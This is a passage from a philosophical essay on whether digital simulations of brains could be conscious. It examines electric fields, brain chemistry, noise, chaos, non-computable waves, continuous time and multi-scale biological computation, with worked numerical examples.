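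This evidence refutes any spike-level model in which neurons influence one another only through synapses. Adding the field's influence looks easy, though. *Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models* (2025), which covers models of whole populations of neurons, represents the field with a single extra term in the voltage equation. *Ephaptic entrainment in hybrid neuronal model* (Cunha, Corso and colleagues, 2022) similarly extends a simple model of a single spiking neuron. But using the same correction for all cells might be too crude, because different cells follow different rhythms. The Allen Institute's *Zapping the right brain cells* reports that in mouse and human tissue, excitatory neurons followed both slow and fast stimulation, while inhibitory neurons mainly followed fast stimulation.

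Neurons' currents produce the brain's electromagnetic fields, so a model that tracks those currents can calculate the fields without extra data. The fields therefore give no reason to think that a practical simulation is impossible, let alone that every digital simulation is. The view that experience belongs to the fields themselves is a separate objection, because it doesn't depend on the simulation leaving out any causes.

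### Neuromodulators, glia and metabolism

Brain chemistry also acts beyond single synapses. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin can spread through tissue and change how readily many neurons respond. Neurons exchange chemical signals with glia, another type of brain cell. McLean's main example is ATP, which carries energy in cells, and he quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao on its many other functions.

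ATP carries signals between astrocytes, a type of glial cell, and the resulting waves of calcium affect neurons. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Neurons also use ATP to make cyclic AMP, a molecule that can change a cell's response to later inputs in less than a second. Cyclic AMP also helps regulate calcium, and so affects how much transmitter a synapse releases.

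Caffeine works mainly by blocking adenosine receptors, so drinking coffee intervenes on this system. A model that contains only spikes and wiring has nothing that corresponds to this intervention. The same is true for many psychiatric drugs, which act on neuromodulators. A pure spike-level model therefore fails more clearly for chemistry than for dendrites.

It is harder to say how finely a model would have to track the chemistry, and McLean offers little evidence on this. Cao's passage lists ways ATP can affect firing, but not how often it does or by how much. Coffee's effects suggest that averages can capture much of what matters, because we can roughly predict how alert people will feel from the dose in milligrams, without tracking each molecule. But the faster effects of cyclic AMP happen inside individual neurons, so an average over a region might miss them.

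Simulating even one chemical value for every synapse might be practical. A commenter on McLean's essay puts the number of synapses in a human brain at 200 to 300 trillion. At four bytes each, 250 trillion values take up a petabyte, which a data centre can easily store, and updating each of them every millisecond would take 2.5 × 10¹⁷ updates a second. Tracking the path of every molecule would be infeasible. So whether chemistry makes simulation impractical depends on whether it is enough to model local concentrations, and we can't tell that from the list of mechanisms. Chemistry doesn't rule out digital simulation in general, because computers already model concentrations and reactions.

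Functionalists sometimes reply that much of this chemistry keeps neurons alive without contributing to what they compute. A laptop stops working when its battery is flat, but no program has to describe the battery. Another commenter suggests that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error. This may be right about blood flow and energy supply, as long as they stay within a range where neurons work normally, but it isn't right about adenosine, which builds up over an ordinary day and changes how the brain behaves. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to vary a chemical within its healthy range and see whether the pattern of firing changes.

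### Noise, lost cells and differences between people

Brains work despite being noisy. The voltage of a layer 5 neuron fluctuates by 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts even without any input, and signals constantly arriving from other cells add much more fluctuation. This may suggest that fine detail can't matter, since the noise would otherwise stop the brain from functioning.

Closure allows for chance, so a model only has to get the probabilities right, not reproduce each random fluctuation. If the exact path of a transmitter molecule is random and has no lasting effect, the modeller can replace it with a random number.

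But a small influence can matter if many cells share it. Suppose each of 10,000 neurons has independent noise of 0.3 millivolts. Averaging over the group reduces the noise by a factor of 100 (the square root of 10,000), to 0.003 millivolts, but a field that shifts every neuron by 0.1 millivolts still shifts the average by 0.1. This is how a field weaker than the noise in any one cell can affect the rhythm of a whole slice. A model can safely treat a detail as noise when it varies independently from cell to cell and soon disappears, which isn't true of fields or adenosine.

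Brains also survive losing cells. Much of the human tissue in the studies that Shapira and colleagues review came from operations for epilepsy or tumours, and the patients still had minds afterwards. Surgeons carefully choose what to remove, so this doesn't show that every part is dispensable. It also doesn't show that the level of spikes is closed, since losing a neuron is itself a change at that level. If anything, it suggests that the level that matters for having a mind is coarser than single neurons, perhaps the activity of whole populations.

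People's brains differ in size, wiring and chemistry, yet everyone whose brain works roughly normally has a mind. So having a mind can't require one exact set of biological values. It might still require those values to stay within some range or to change together in a certain way, and a model that omitted them might not capture that range or pattern.

### How many details would a model have to add?

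McLean expects the model never to stop needing repairs. If we add ATP, its movement depends on electric fields, ion channels and temperature, and if we add those, they depend on further things. The model therefore cannot stay both simple and closed. He also argues that although each mechanism is a doubtful case on its own, there are so many that at least one probably matters.

Suppose 20 candidate mechanisms each have an independent 10% chance of mattering to the mind. The chance that at least one matters is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so a model that leaves them all out is probably wrong. But on the same assumptions we should expect only two to matter, and the chance that more than five do is about 1%. Adding two mechanisms to the model, or even five, might be manageable. To show that no practical model will do, McLean needs the mechanisms that matter to be numerous or to take a great deal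 of computation to simulate. A commenter makes much the same point.

McLean could reply that the chances aren't independent, because the mechanisms are entangled and adding one forces us to add the rest. Whether it does depends on how much each addition improves accuracy. Temperature affects almost every chemical reaction in the brain, but a single temperature for each region might capture nearly all of that influence. We can stop adding mechanisms when what is still missing makes too little difference to matter, unless tiny errors grow quickly, as they do in chaotic systems. Milinkovic and Aru make the stronger claim that the brain's scales depend on one another so closely that no level can be described on its own.

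How closed a level must be depends on what we want from the simulation. One commenter proposes that a level that is 99.9% closed would be enough for consciousness, and that 95% probably would be too, though nobody has defined such a percentage for a whole brain. Another objects that McLean's evidence counts at most against a perfect replica of a particular person's mind, not against a simulation that is conscious in its own way. McLean replies that his practical version requires the simulation to have the same experience as the person. That standard is demanding, since a bad night's sleep is enough to change a person's experience. A functionalist could settle for a simulation that differs from the person no more than she differs from her usual self when she is very tired.

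## Do continuous dynamics do something that digital approximation cannot?

Adding mechanisms to a brain model helps only if the remaining errors stay small, and in some continuous systems they don't. Seth argues more broadly that continuous, random and chaotic processes go beyond what Turing machines can compute exactly. Digital computers are Turing machines, which manipulate a finite set of symbols by a finite set of rules. He accepts, though, that computers approximate these processes all the time.

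An objection of this kind can rest on any of four claims:

- a continuous quantity has infinitely many digits, and all of them may matter;
- in a chaotic system, rounding errors grow until the simulation is wrong;
- some continuous systems do things that no program could work out, however long it ran;
- experience needs continuous time, so a process that runs in steps can't have it.

These claims are independent. For example, the best-known non-computable system isn't chaotic, and someone who thinks experience needs continuous time wouldn't be satisfied by a digital model with unlimited precision.

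### How many digits does a noisy voltage have?

Suppose a neuron's voltage can vary over a range of 100 millivolts and noise shifts it at random by 0.1 to 1 millivolt. Two voltages that differ by less than the noise have almost the same effects, so the range contains roughly 100 to 1,000 distinguishable levels. Labelling that many levels takes 7 to 10 bits, since log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 and log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. Near −65 millivolts, the 32-bit format described earlier can represent values about 0.0000076 millivolts apart, a spacing about 13,000 times finer than the smaller noise figure.

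This estimate assumes a single cell at a single moment, with noise that has no pattern and is not averaged out. The effect of weak electric fields on whole groups of neurons shows that these assumptions can fail. But averaging adds precision slowly. A million independent readings would reduce the noise 1,000-fold, adding only another 10 bits.

Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, suggest a general version of this idea. They conjecture that a noisy system with M bits of memory, meaning about 2ᴹ states that remain distinguishable, can compute only what a digital machine with comparable memory could. They admit that this is hard to make precise for every system. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports proofs of a similar limit for several kinds of dynamics and noise.

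An objector might reply that a voltage still has an exact value, even if nothing can distinguish it from nearby values. A number is computable if a single program can calculate it to any requested accuracy. The number π is computable, but most real numbers aren't, because there are more real numbers than programs. Piccinini argued on these grounds that most physical processes turn one uncomputable number into another, which no Turing machine can do.

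Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, answer that this makes the claim that physics is computable false for an uninteresting reason. The more useful question is whether a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy, which they regard as an open empirical question. Piccinini's argument applies to a planet's orbit as much as to a brain, yet astronomers can still model orbits.

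Randomness raises a similar issue. Copeland and Shagrir note that no program can generate an infinite sequence that is truly random. But a brain makes only finitely many random choices in a lifetime, and closure requires a model to match the probabilities of those choices, not their outcomes. A computer can also take random numbers from a physical source of noise.

### When small errors double

Chaos is a problem even if a model starts with more than enough digits. For example, one chaotic rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289.

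Writing x as sin²θ shows how errors grow. The rule then gives 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. Computers commonly store numbers to about 16 decimal places, so the first error is about 10⁻¹⁶.

| Steps | Typical error in x |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10 | 10⁻¹³ |
| 20 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 30 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 40 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 53 | 0.9 |

After about 53 steps, the error is nearly as large as the whole range, and the computed value no longer approximates the exact one. Each extra binary digit delays this by one step. With 100 decimal digits, or about 332 binary digits, the computation stays accurate for roughly 330 steps. Long exact forecasts of a chaotic system therefore take a lot of computation, but they are not impossible.

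Noise usually makes the forecast wrong much sooner than rounding does. If a physical system followed this rule with noise of about 10⁻⁴ at each step, it would diverge from its noise-free path after about 13 steps, and two identical copies would drift apart just as quickly. If the brain is chaotic, a perfect physical copy of a brain would soon differ from the original, yet nobody would conclude that the copy had no mind. So having a mind can't require following the original's exact path.

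Campero and colleagues describe another argument from chaos, by Landgrebe and Smith, who think consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment. Landgrebe and Smith object that engineers design digital systems to suppress chaos. This is true of a chip's voltages, since a storage loop corrects small disturbances. But the same chip can apply the rule 4x(1 − x) repeatedly, and small differences between the stored numbers then grow. Suppressing chaos in the voltages therefore doesn't suppress it in the model the chip runs, which is where any chaos that matters to a mind would be.

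### Weather, climate and minds

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, point out that chaotic systems don't behave arbitrarily, because their paths settle onto attractors, sets of states that limit where the system can go. In the example above, almost every starting point produces a path that spends a third of its steps below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. Two paths can share these proportions even if they soon have nothing else in common.

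They compare this to the weather. Tiny numerical differences quickly produce different forecasts, but computer simulations still capture important features of weather systems, such as a hurricane's size, speed, formation and eye. Braverman and colleagues use a similar example, in which forecasters can't say whether it will rain on Wednesday but can give a fairly accurate range of temperatures for a date next year.

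A digital model doesn't automatically preserve long-run statistics. Suppose a program stores the angle θ as a fraction of a half-turn, using 53 binary digits. Each doubling of the angle moves every digit one place to the left, and the program drops any whole half-turns. After 53 steps all the stored digits are 0, so x stays at 0. Computing 4x(1 − x) directly usually gives nearly the right proportions over a long run, because rounding keeps disturbing the later digits. Modellers therefore have to check that their method preserves the statistics they care about.

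Braverman and colleagues explain that some noise-free systems are complex enough to act as general-purpose computers, and that even their long-run statistics can be impossible to compute. They prove that adding a little random noise removes this obstacle for a large class of systems confined to a bounded space. This works even though the noise makes the system's next few steps harder to predict.

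The climate comparison has a weakness because a climate is an average over many years, while a mind has particular thoughts in a particular order. Statistics are also too easy to match, since a list of random numbers could fall into the three ranges in the right proportions even if no number depended on the one before it. Functionalists therefore need the model to follow nearly the right rule from each state to the next, including after an intervention.

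Rounding doesn't prevent that. At each step, the program applies the rule to within about 10⁻¹⁶, and for this rule, the computed path stays close to an exact path from a slightly different starting point. Likewise, a simulated brain might have a thought that the original never had but could have had. The simulation would be poor at predicting what a particular person will think next week, but it could still have the causal structure of a mind.

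Klatzmann and Doerig ask why chaos should be crucial for consciousness when it isn't crucial for the formation of hurricanes. An objector could answer by naming a feature of experience that depends on the exact path of the brain's dynamics, but that feature would have to persist despite the brain's own noise.

### A wave that no program can predict

The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a continuous system for which some exact answers are impossible to compute at all. The system is an ordinary wave in three dimensions, released from rest, which obeys the equation

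∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z².

Here u is the wave's height at each place and time. They proved that, for some waves, a program can compute the starting wave everywhere to any accuracy, but no program can do the same for the later wave. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) gives a version in which the starting wave has continuous slopes and the wave's height at one point, at time 2π, is an uncomputable number.

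The construction encodes information in the slopes of the starting wave. If the wave is the same in every direction, with height f(r) at distance r from the centre, then its height at the centre at time t is f(t) + t f′(t). A steep enough ripple can change the slope f′ significantly even if it is too small to change f much.

Suppose a program runs all possible programs a little at a time and lists the number of each one that stops, as a(1), a(2), a(3) and so on. Now consider the sum

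S = 2⁻ᵃ⁽¹⁾ + 2⁻ᵃ⁽²⁾ + 2⁻ᵃ⁽³⁾ + …

S is a definite number, but its binary digits record which programs eventually stop, and Turing proved that no program can work this out in general. *On Measurement and Computation* (2011) describes how Pour-El and her colleagues built a starting wave from a number like this.

In a simplified version, the starting wave is a sum of ripples around a sphere of radius 1. The first ripple has a height of at most 1/2, the next at most 1/4 and so on, so a program can compute the starting wave to any accuracy by ignoring the later ripples. But ripple number i adds 2⁻ᵃ⁽ⁱ⁾ to the slope at distance 1, and even a very late ripple might add as much as 1/2. If all the ripples have zero height at that distance, the height at the centre at time 1 is S.

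*Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* gives the general theorem behind this. Under certain technical conditions, a linear process turns every computable input into a computable output exactly when it is bounded, meaning that the change in the output is never more than some fixed multiple of the change in the input. The three-dimensional wave isn't bounded if we measure changes by height alone, because a ripple of negligible height can have a large effect at the centre. A wave released from rest in one dimension is bounded by the same measure, because its later height is the average of two starting heights, as the formula in *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) shows.

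The result therefore depends on what information the program receives about the starting wave. In *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (1999), Weihrauch and Zhong prove that a program can compute the later wave if it receives the starting slopes as well as the heights.

Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considers whether someone could use such a wave to build a machine that computes more than a Turing machine can. An experimenter can't prepare the special wave exactly, because she would have to control infinitely many details. If she only approximates its height more and more closely, the later waves need not get closer to the right answer. They do get closer if she also controls the slopes, but no program can compute which slopes she should use.

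This effect is even less likely in a noisy brain. If a signal has a range of 100 millivolts and 0.1 millivolts of noise, ripples after about the tenth would be smaller than the noise, and a program can easily add up the first ten. Many signals in the brain also spread by diffusion, which flattens fine ripples instead of focusing them. Because neurons aren't linear, the theorem about linear processes doesn't prove that brains are computable, but it gives no reason to think brains are uncomputable.

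*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* reports that noisy analog neural networks can't even do everything a finite-state automaton can, because noise limits how reliably they can store information. Copeland and Shagrir describe an idealised machine that might compute what no Turing machine can, but the most realistic design needs a huge rotating black hole. Campero and colleagues leave open whether brains compute anything uncomputable and, if they do, whether consciousness needs it.

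### Does experience need continuous time?

Even an accurate digital model runs in steps. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that only the order of the steps matters in an algorithm. A microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps without changing the computation. By contrast, a living brain has to resist physical decay at every moment, and experience seems to flow instead of jumping from one state to the next. Fekete and a co-author argued earlier that only machines that run in continuous time could be conscious.

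An algorithm may not specify how long its steps take, but a brain model can still represent durations. If one spike arrives 5 milliseconds before another, the model can record the interval and calculate its effect, however long the calculation takes. Engineers can also require a program to respond to outside events within a set time. An airbag controller fails if it gives the right answer a second late. Campero and colleagues think that making timing part of the computation conflicts with some strict definitions of computational functionalism but preserves its spirit.

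The fact that experience seems continuous is weak evidence that the process behind it is continuous. A film looks smooth at 24 still frames a second, although this example isn't decisive because the viewer's brain does the smoothing. But nobody can tell by introspection whether their experience has nanosecond gaps.

*A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) proposes a theory in which consciousness works in discrete steps. Ten million unconscious processors compete in pairs to have their information broadcast to all the others. If each step lasts 100 milliseconds, information takes about 2.4 seconds to become conscious. A theory of consciousness therefore needn't assume continuous time, though this one isn't evidence that discrete experience is possible.

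In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Continuous time is one example. Seth himself describes the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning weights control the flow of steam without digital steps. If continuous time is what digital computers lack, an analog machine could have it without being alive.

According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano argues that digital computers can't be conscious because they run in simulated time and can be paused. He leaves open whether artificial hardware that runs in continuous time could be conscious. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* illustrates the argument by asking whether a supposedly conscious simulation would be stuck in a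 single experience for a year if someone slowed its clock to one cycle a year. The essay compares consciousness to music, which exists only as it flows through time.

A functionalist can answer that the simulated person wouldn't notice if the simulation ran slowly or was interrupted. As *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) points out, people inside a closed simulation can measure time only by other events in the simulation, which would slow down too. Music played at one note a year is no longer music to us, because we don't slow down with it. The answer assumes that the simulated person is conscious, so it can't show that she is. But it does show that slowing or interrupting the simulation needn't stretch her experience.

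Buonomano's argument also relies heavily on the possibility of pausing the simulation, even if no one ever does. If a simulation that runs from beginning to end without stopping still has no experience, the reason, on this argument, must be that someone could have paused it. Opponents of functionalism then have to explain why a pause that never happens would matter, much as functionalists earlier had to explain how an unused connection could affect experience.

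Buonomano could answer that the ability to pause a simulation is only a symptom of the real problem, its lack of continuous change. But the chip's voltages do change continuously between clock ticks. He would have to show that the variables representing the brain must also change continuously, and not just the hardware.

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers another possibility for language models, which generate text in separate steps and can be paused indefinitely between them. We might come to describe such a system as conscious but find that our usual concepts of time don't apply to its experience. The discrete steps would then affect what its experience was like without affecting whether it had any.

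The essay in The Transmitter also points out that a computer may not update every part of a model at the same instant, and that the order depends on the hardware. Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, distinguishes two views on whether this matters. On the first, Chord, the ingredients of a unified experience must occur at the same time, like the notes of a chord. On the second, Arpeggio, they only have to occur within the same short period, like the notes of a melody. If Chord is right, software running on a strictly sequential machine can't have any experience that needs two or more simultaneous ingredients.

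Bennett cites evidence that consciousness depends on synchronised brain activity. But signals take time to cross the brain, so neurons synchronise only approximately, which fits Arpeggio at least as well as Chord. A fast computer could update a small model one part at a time and still finish within a millisecond. Chord also does not rule out parallel hardware, since many registers on a chip can change at the same clock tick.

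## Can a simulated agent have the same structure across scales as a living one?

A simulation could get the timing of every neuron right and still differ from a living brain in how its large and small parts depend on one another. In an animal, molecules, cells, tissues and the whole body constrain one another. In the heart, for example, channels in each cell's membrane let charged particles through, which changes the membrane's voltage and so affects which channels open next. Each cell's pulse triggers its neighbours, so a wave of contraction crosses the tissue. If the animal runs from a predator, adrenaline reaches the heart and makes some of the channels pass more current, so the activity of the whole animal changes how single molecules behave.

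The whole constrains a part in the sense that the part's behaviour depends on what all the other parts are doing. This doesn't require a new kind of force. Adrenaline, for example, is a molecule that acts on the channels by ordinary chemistry.

In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2026) describes a similar loop in the brain. Neurons send spikes to particular other neurons, while ions flow back and forth across billions of membranes in slower rhythms that span large areas. The rhythms affect when neurons spike, and the spikes affect the rhythms. He thinks the network of cell-to-cell effects can physically exist in a computer's hardware, but a program can only represent the rhythms.

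### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru have built a theory around this kind of difference. In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, they argue that brains compute, but differently from conventional computers. They call their 2026 theory biological computationalism and place it between computational functionalism and biological naturalism.

Some researchers think computation in the brain is hybrid, meaning that sudden events and continuous changes drive each other. For example, a gradual rise in a neuron's voltage triggers a sudden spike, which then changes the voltages and chemical concentrations around it. Some neurons never spike and instead pass on a smoothly varying voltage. When many spiking neurons feed into one of them, its voltage acts as a running summary of their activity.

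Milinkovic and Aru also think the brain is scale-inseparable, meaning that no level, from ion channels to whole-brain activity, follows rules that leave out the others. They call the brain a "heterarchy" because no level is privileged, whereas a hierarchy ranks each level above or below another.

Finally, brain computation is metabolically grounded. The brain has little energy available, and on this theory that affects what it computes as well as how fast. Some neurons, for example, adjust their potassium channels instead of adding more sodium channels, so each spike uses less energy. Keeping separate layers for software and hardware would use too much energy, so evolution reused the same parts at several scales. A brain's activity and its physical structure also keep changing each other, as when dendrites grow new spines, which Milinkovic and Aru call "dynamico-structural co-determination".

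Engineers, by contrast, build separations into conventional computers. They keep memory apart from the circuits that do arithmetic. The instruction set, a fixed list of operations the processor can carry out, hides the transistors from the program, so the same program can run on chips with quite different circuits. Milinkovic and Aru mean that the steps of an algorithm form a closed level, though they don't deny that software needs hardware to run. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, Milinkovic says that the brain has no clean line between software and hardware, and that changing the implementation changes the computation.

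The theory doesn't restrict minds to living things. Milinkovic says a machine made of other materials might be conscious if it computed in the right way, and Milinkovic and Aru suggest brain-like chips, fluids and fields as possible hardware. They regard their criteria as necessary at best, so a machine that met all of them might still not be conscious.

Even the claim of necessity needs more support. Dror and colleagues point out that the theory appeals to features of experience such as its unity and sensitivity to context, but doesn't show why these require hybrid or scale-inseparable computation. That may only be how brains happen to produce them. Klatzmann and Doerig make the same point with arithmetic, which relies on biology in people but not in calculators.

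### The brain's levels and the computer's levels

The contrast between brains and computers also involves two different sets of levels. The brain has levels such as ion channels, neurons and populations of neurons, while the computer has transistors, bits, instructions and programs. A computer that simulates a brain has both sets, because the simulated channels, neurons and populations are variables in its program.

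Engineers have separated a chip's bits from its transistors, but that separation lies below the simulation and doesn't separate the simulated neurons from the simulated channels. If the model's equations make the channels depend on the activity of the whole population of neurons, the variables that represent the channels depend on it too.

Scale-inseparability counts against simple models of the brain. If no coarse level of the brain is even approximately closed, a whole-brain model might need more detail than any computer could handle. That would make whole-brain simulation impractical, but it would not refute the idea that a detailed enough simulation would have the brain's causal structure.

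Milinkovic and Aru want more than this. They say that a biological system is multi-scale in its own structure, and that a simulation can't supply this. A very small system can show what a simulation of several scales has and lacks.

### An average that links every unit

Suppose there are four units, and a number gives the state of each. At each step, a unit moves halfway from its own state to the average of all four. But a unit that starts the step at 8 or more fires, and ends the step at 0 instead. If m is the average, a unit in state x therefore has the next state

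x′ = ½x + ½m if x is below 8, and x′ = 0 otherwise.

If the units start at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and the next states are 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 0.

This system is hybrid in a small way, because gradual changes can set off sudden events. Its two scales are also inseparable. The average alone doesn't determine the next average. Here it fell from 5 to 3.375, but it would have stayed at 5 if all four units had started at 5. A unit's own state doesn't determine its next state either, because that usually depends on the average.

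One way to build the system is with a dish of salt water and four identical capacitors, which store charge. Each capacitor connects to the water through the tip of a thin wire. If nearly all the electrical resistance is at the tips, the rest of the water has a single voltage, which is the average of the four capacitors' voltages. The electric field in the water links the capacitors by driving charge between them, and in some fixed time, say a millisecond, each capacitor's voltage moves halfway to the average. A switch then empties any capacitor that started the millisecond at 8 millivolts or more.

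A computer can simulate the same system with five stored numbers, one for each unit and one for the average. A loop adds the four units' numbers, divides by four and stores the result. A second loop reads each unit's number and the average, works out the unit's next state and writes it back.

Suppose an experimenter raises the first unit from 2 to 6 just before the step begins. In both the dish and the computer, the average rises to 6, and the next states are 6, 5, 6 and 0. The second and third units each end up 0.5 higher than they would have otherwise, although the experimenter didn't change them directly.

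She can also intervene on the whole. In the dish, she attaches a power supply to the water and holds it at 10 millivolts. In the computer, she overwrites the stored average with 10. Either way, the next states are 6, 7, 8 and 0, and the third unit, now at 8, fires on the following step.

The second match depends on how the programmer wrote the program. She could have left out the stored average and calculated each unit's next state as half its own number plus an eighth of each of the four numbers. This program gives the same results if no one intervenes. But it has no single place where an experimenter could hold the average at 10, so the experimenter would have to alter the calculation for every unit. Kanai and Ma describe a similar pair of machines. One is a loop that keeps updating the same two stored bits, and the other is a chain of circuits with a new pair of bits for every step. The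 outputs are the same, but holding one bit fixed takes a single change in the loop and a separate change at every step in the chain. If a mind needs a component that persists from step to step, only the loop has the right organisation.

| | Dish of salt water | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Raising one unit raises others | Yes | Yes |
| A single change can hold the average fixed | Yes | Only if the program stores the average |
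| The same average can lead to different next averages | Yes | Yes |
| The units act on one another simultaneously | Yes | No, the loop takes them one at a time |
| The average is a property of something that surrounds the wire tips | Yes | No, it is a number with its own place in memory |
| The average can go wrong while the units stay the same | Only if something outside acts on the water | Yes, if a memory fault changes it |

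Because of this difference in timing, the dish and the computer respond alike to changes made between steps, but not to changes made within a step. If the experimenter disturbs a capacitor partway through the millisecond, the disturbance starts to spread at once. If she changes a unit's stored number just after the loop has added it, the change doesn't affect the average until the next step. Godfrey-Smith uses timing in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023) to argue that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no real sense, and that two systems are only ever functionally similar to some degree.

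The last row of the table is about parts and wholes. The charges in the dish produce the water's voltage, so the voltage can't drift away from the average. The program stores the average as a fifth number, separate from the four units' values. If a fault changed it to 10, the program would keep using 10 even though the units still averaged 5.

### Simulated scales in a single kind of memory

A functionalist can reply that a better program would close most of these gaps. It could divide the simulated water into thousands of small regions and track the charge in each, with many short steps per simulated millisecond. The charges in the regions would then determine the voltage of the water as a whole, as they do in the dish, and the program would not store a separate number for the average. The experimenter would hold the water at 10 millivolts by adding a simulated power supply. If distance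 mattered, the program could store each unit's position, and changing the position would change the unit's effects.

The same method could in principle work for a heart or a brain. Simulated adrenaline would alter simulated channels, whose currents would change the beat of simulated tissue. Molecules, cells and tissues would all exist as patterns in the program's variables, and each would constrain the others.

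The reply is that the computer realises all these scales at one physical scale. A human brain is about 15 million times as wide as one of its channel proteins. But if a program stores one number for a channel and another for the strength of a brain-wide rhythm, both can take up 32 memory cells of the same size, and the processor can add to either in the same time. A simulated cell doesn't physically contain its simulated molecules, because the numbers representing them could be stored anywhere in memory. Godfrey-Smith thinks that for a machine to have rhythms of its own, the sizes and shapes of its parts would have to affect how the rhythms keep going, and its nodes would need something like cell membranes.

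This is only partly right. If the rhythm is a pattern across the numbers for a million simulated neurons, rather than a separately stored number, it takes up a million times as much memory as one neuron's number. Durations differ too. Suppose a channel stays open for a millisecond, a slow wave lasts a second, and each simulation step covers a tenth of a millisecond. The opening takes 10 steps and the wave takes 10,000. If the computer spends equal time on each step, the wave lasts 1,000 times as long as the opening in real time too, however fast the computer runs.

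A computer can have processes of different sizes and durations, but the physical distance between its parts doesn't determine how they affect each other. In tissue, a neuron's field weakens with distance, whereas moving a number to another part of a computer's memory doesn't change what it affects, provided the program can still access it.

The mismatch is greatest for metabolism. A program can track the energy in each simulated cell and stop the cell from firing when it runs out, but the computer's own survival doesn't depend on what the simulated cell does unless someone connects the two. The chip stays powered when a simulated cell runs out of energy, and a power cut stops every cell, however much simulated energy it has left. Bishop and Nasuto set an even higher standard, arguing that even living neurons would bring no meaning of their own to a computing device if engineers used them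 merely as components, without the self-maintaining activity that gives them significance in an organism.

### Scale as a relation among variables

Both sides can accept every row of the table and still disagree about what a scale is. On one view, a scale is a physical size and duration. On the other, it is a position in the pattern of how variables depend on one another, so a variable belongs to a larger scale if it summarises many others.

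Milinkovic and Aru speak of physical scales, but their evidence concerns relations among variables. It uses dynamical dependence, a measure that Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth developed. A researcher summarises many signals with a few variables, then measures how much the full set of signals improves predictions of those variables beyond what the variables' own past provides. If there is no improvement, the summary is closed, and the greater the improvement, the more integrated the scales are. In the four-unit system, knowing all the states improves predictions of the next average, so the dependence is greater than zero.

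The results fit the theory fairly well, except in REM sleep, when dependence was low even though people often have vivid dreams. Dependence was higher in people who were awake than in people in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Ketamine sometimes preserved or even increased it, which may also fit the theory, since people often report dreamlike experiences on ketamine. The "scales" in this work are numbers of variables, not physical sizes. An accurate simulation would produce signals with the same statistics and get about the same score, so this evidence can't show that a simulation lacks scale integration.

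The same is true of Riddle and Schooler's (2024) model. *Hierarchical consciousness* proposes that the brain contains "observer windows" nested inside one another. Each window is a bounded system that brings information together. Windows range from single neurons to whole regions, and our unified experience probably belongs to the one at the top. Signals within a window rise and fall together, while windows of the same scale communicate through signals that rise and fall with a time lag between them. Larger, slower windows exchange information with smaller, faster ones through cross-frequency coupling, in which the strength of a fast wave depends on the phase of a slow one.

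To measure this coupling, a researcher records the fast wave's strength M and the slow wave's phase θ at N moments and calculates

|Σ M e^(iθ)| / N.

If the strengths at four evenly spaced phases are 3, 2, 1 and 2, the coupling is |3 + 2i − 1 − 2i| / 4 = 0.5. If the strength is always 2, the coupling is 0. The formula gives the same answer for a brain and a simulation that produces the same waves. Riddle and Schooler are agnostic about the mechanism behind these signals and say the signals may not be sufficient for consciousness, so their model leaves open whether a simulated hierarchy would be enough.

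Multiscale competency is the biologist Michael Levin's idea that cells, organs and organisms all adapt in pursuit of goals, as Bennett (2024) explains in *Meat Meets Machine! Multiscale Competency Enables Causal Learning*. The cells' behavior determines the organism's, and the organism constrains its cells. This can fail, as in cancer, when cells cut off from the rest of the body go back to pursuing their own goals.

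Bennett formalizes this. Each level has a task and a policy, which constrains how it carries out the task. If policies A, B and C would work for one cell, and C and D for another, only C can give the two cells a common goal. "Weak" policies, which leave the most options open, are the most likely to be shared. Whatever a level's policy allows becomes the vocabulary of the level above, meaning the set of distinctions it has to work with. Bennett proves that the more adaptable a level is, the weaker the policy below it must be.

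A computer's instruction set breaks this chain because it never adapts. Bennett compares it to a window that can't move to get a better view. He argues that this rigidity makes computers worse at learning causes from few examples, and speculates that it may be why a computer could recall something without feeling anything.

But a program can simulate cells that adapt, and organs made of those cells. The instruction set would then lie below all the simulated levels, much as the fixed laws of chemistry lie below living cells. Bennett could answer that people insert the instruction set partway up, and that it limits everything above it. That limit may well make learning less efficient, but it doesn't stop the simulated levels from constraining one another. He also says that his layers are descriptions of behaviour and could apply to systems unlike biology, which fits the relational view of scale.

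### Scale as physical extent

In *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem*, Gómez-Emilsson (2022) sides firmly with physical extent. He works at the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, and assumes that the universe is one huge field of consciousness. To explain what divides it into separate minds, he proposes that a physical field, perhaps the brain's electromagnetic field, forms closed pockets whose boundaries are the same for every observer. A pocket can also behave as a unit. When a balloon vibrates, for example, the vibration depends on the balloon's whole shape, so every patch of the surface carries information about the whole.

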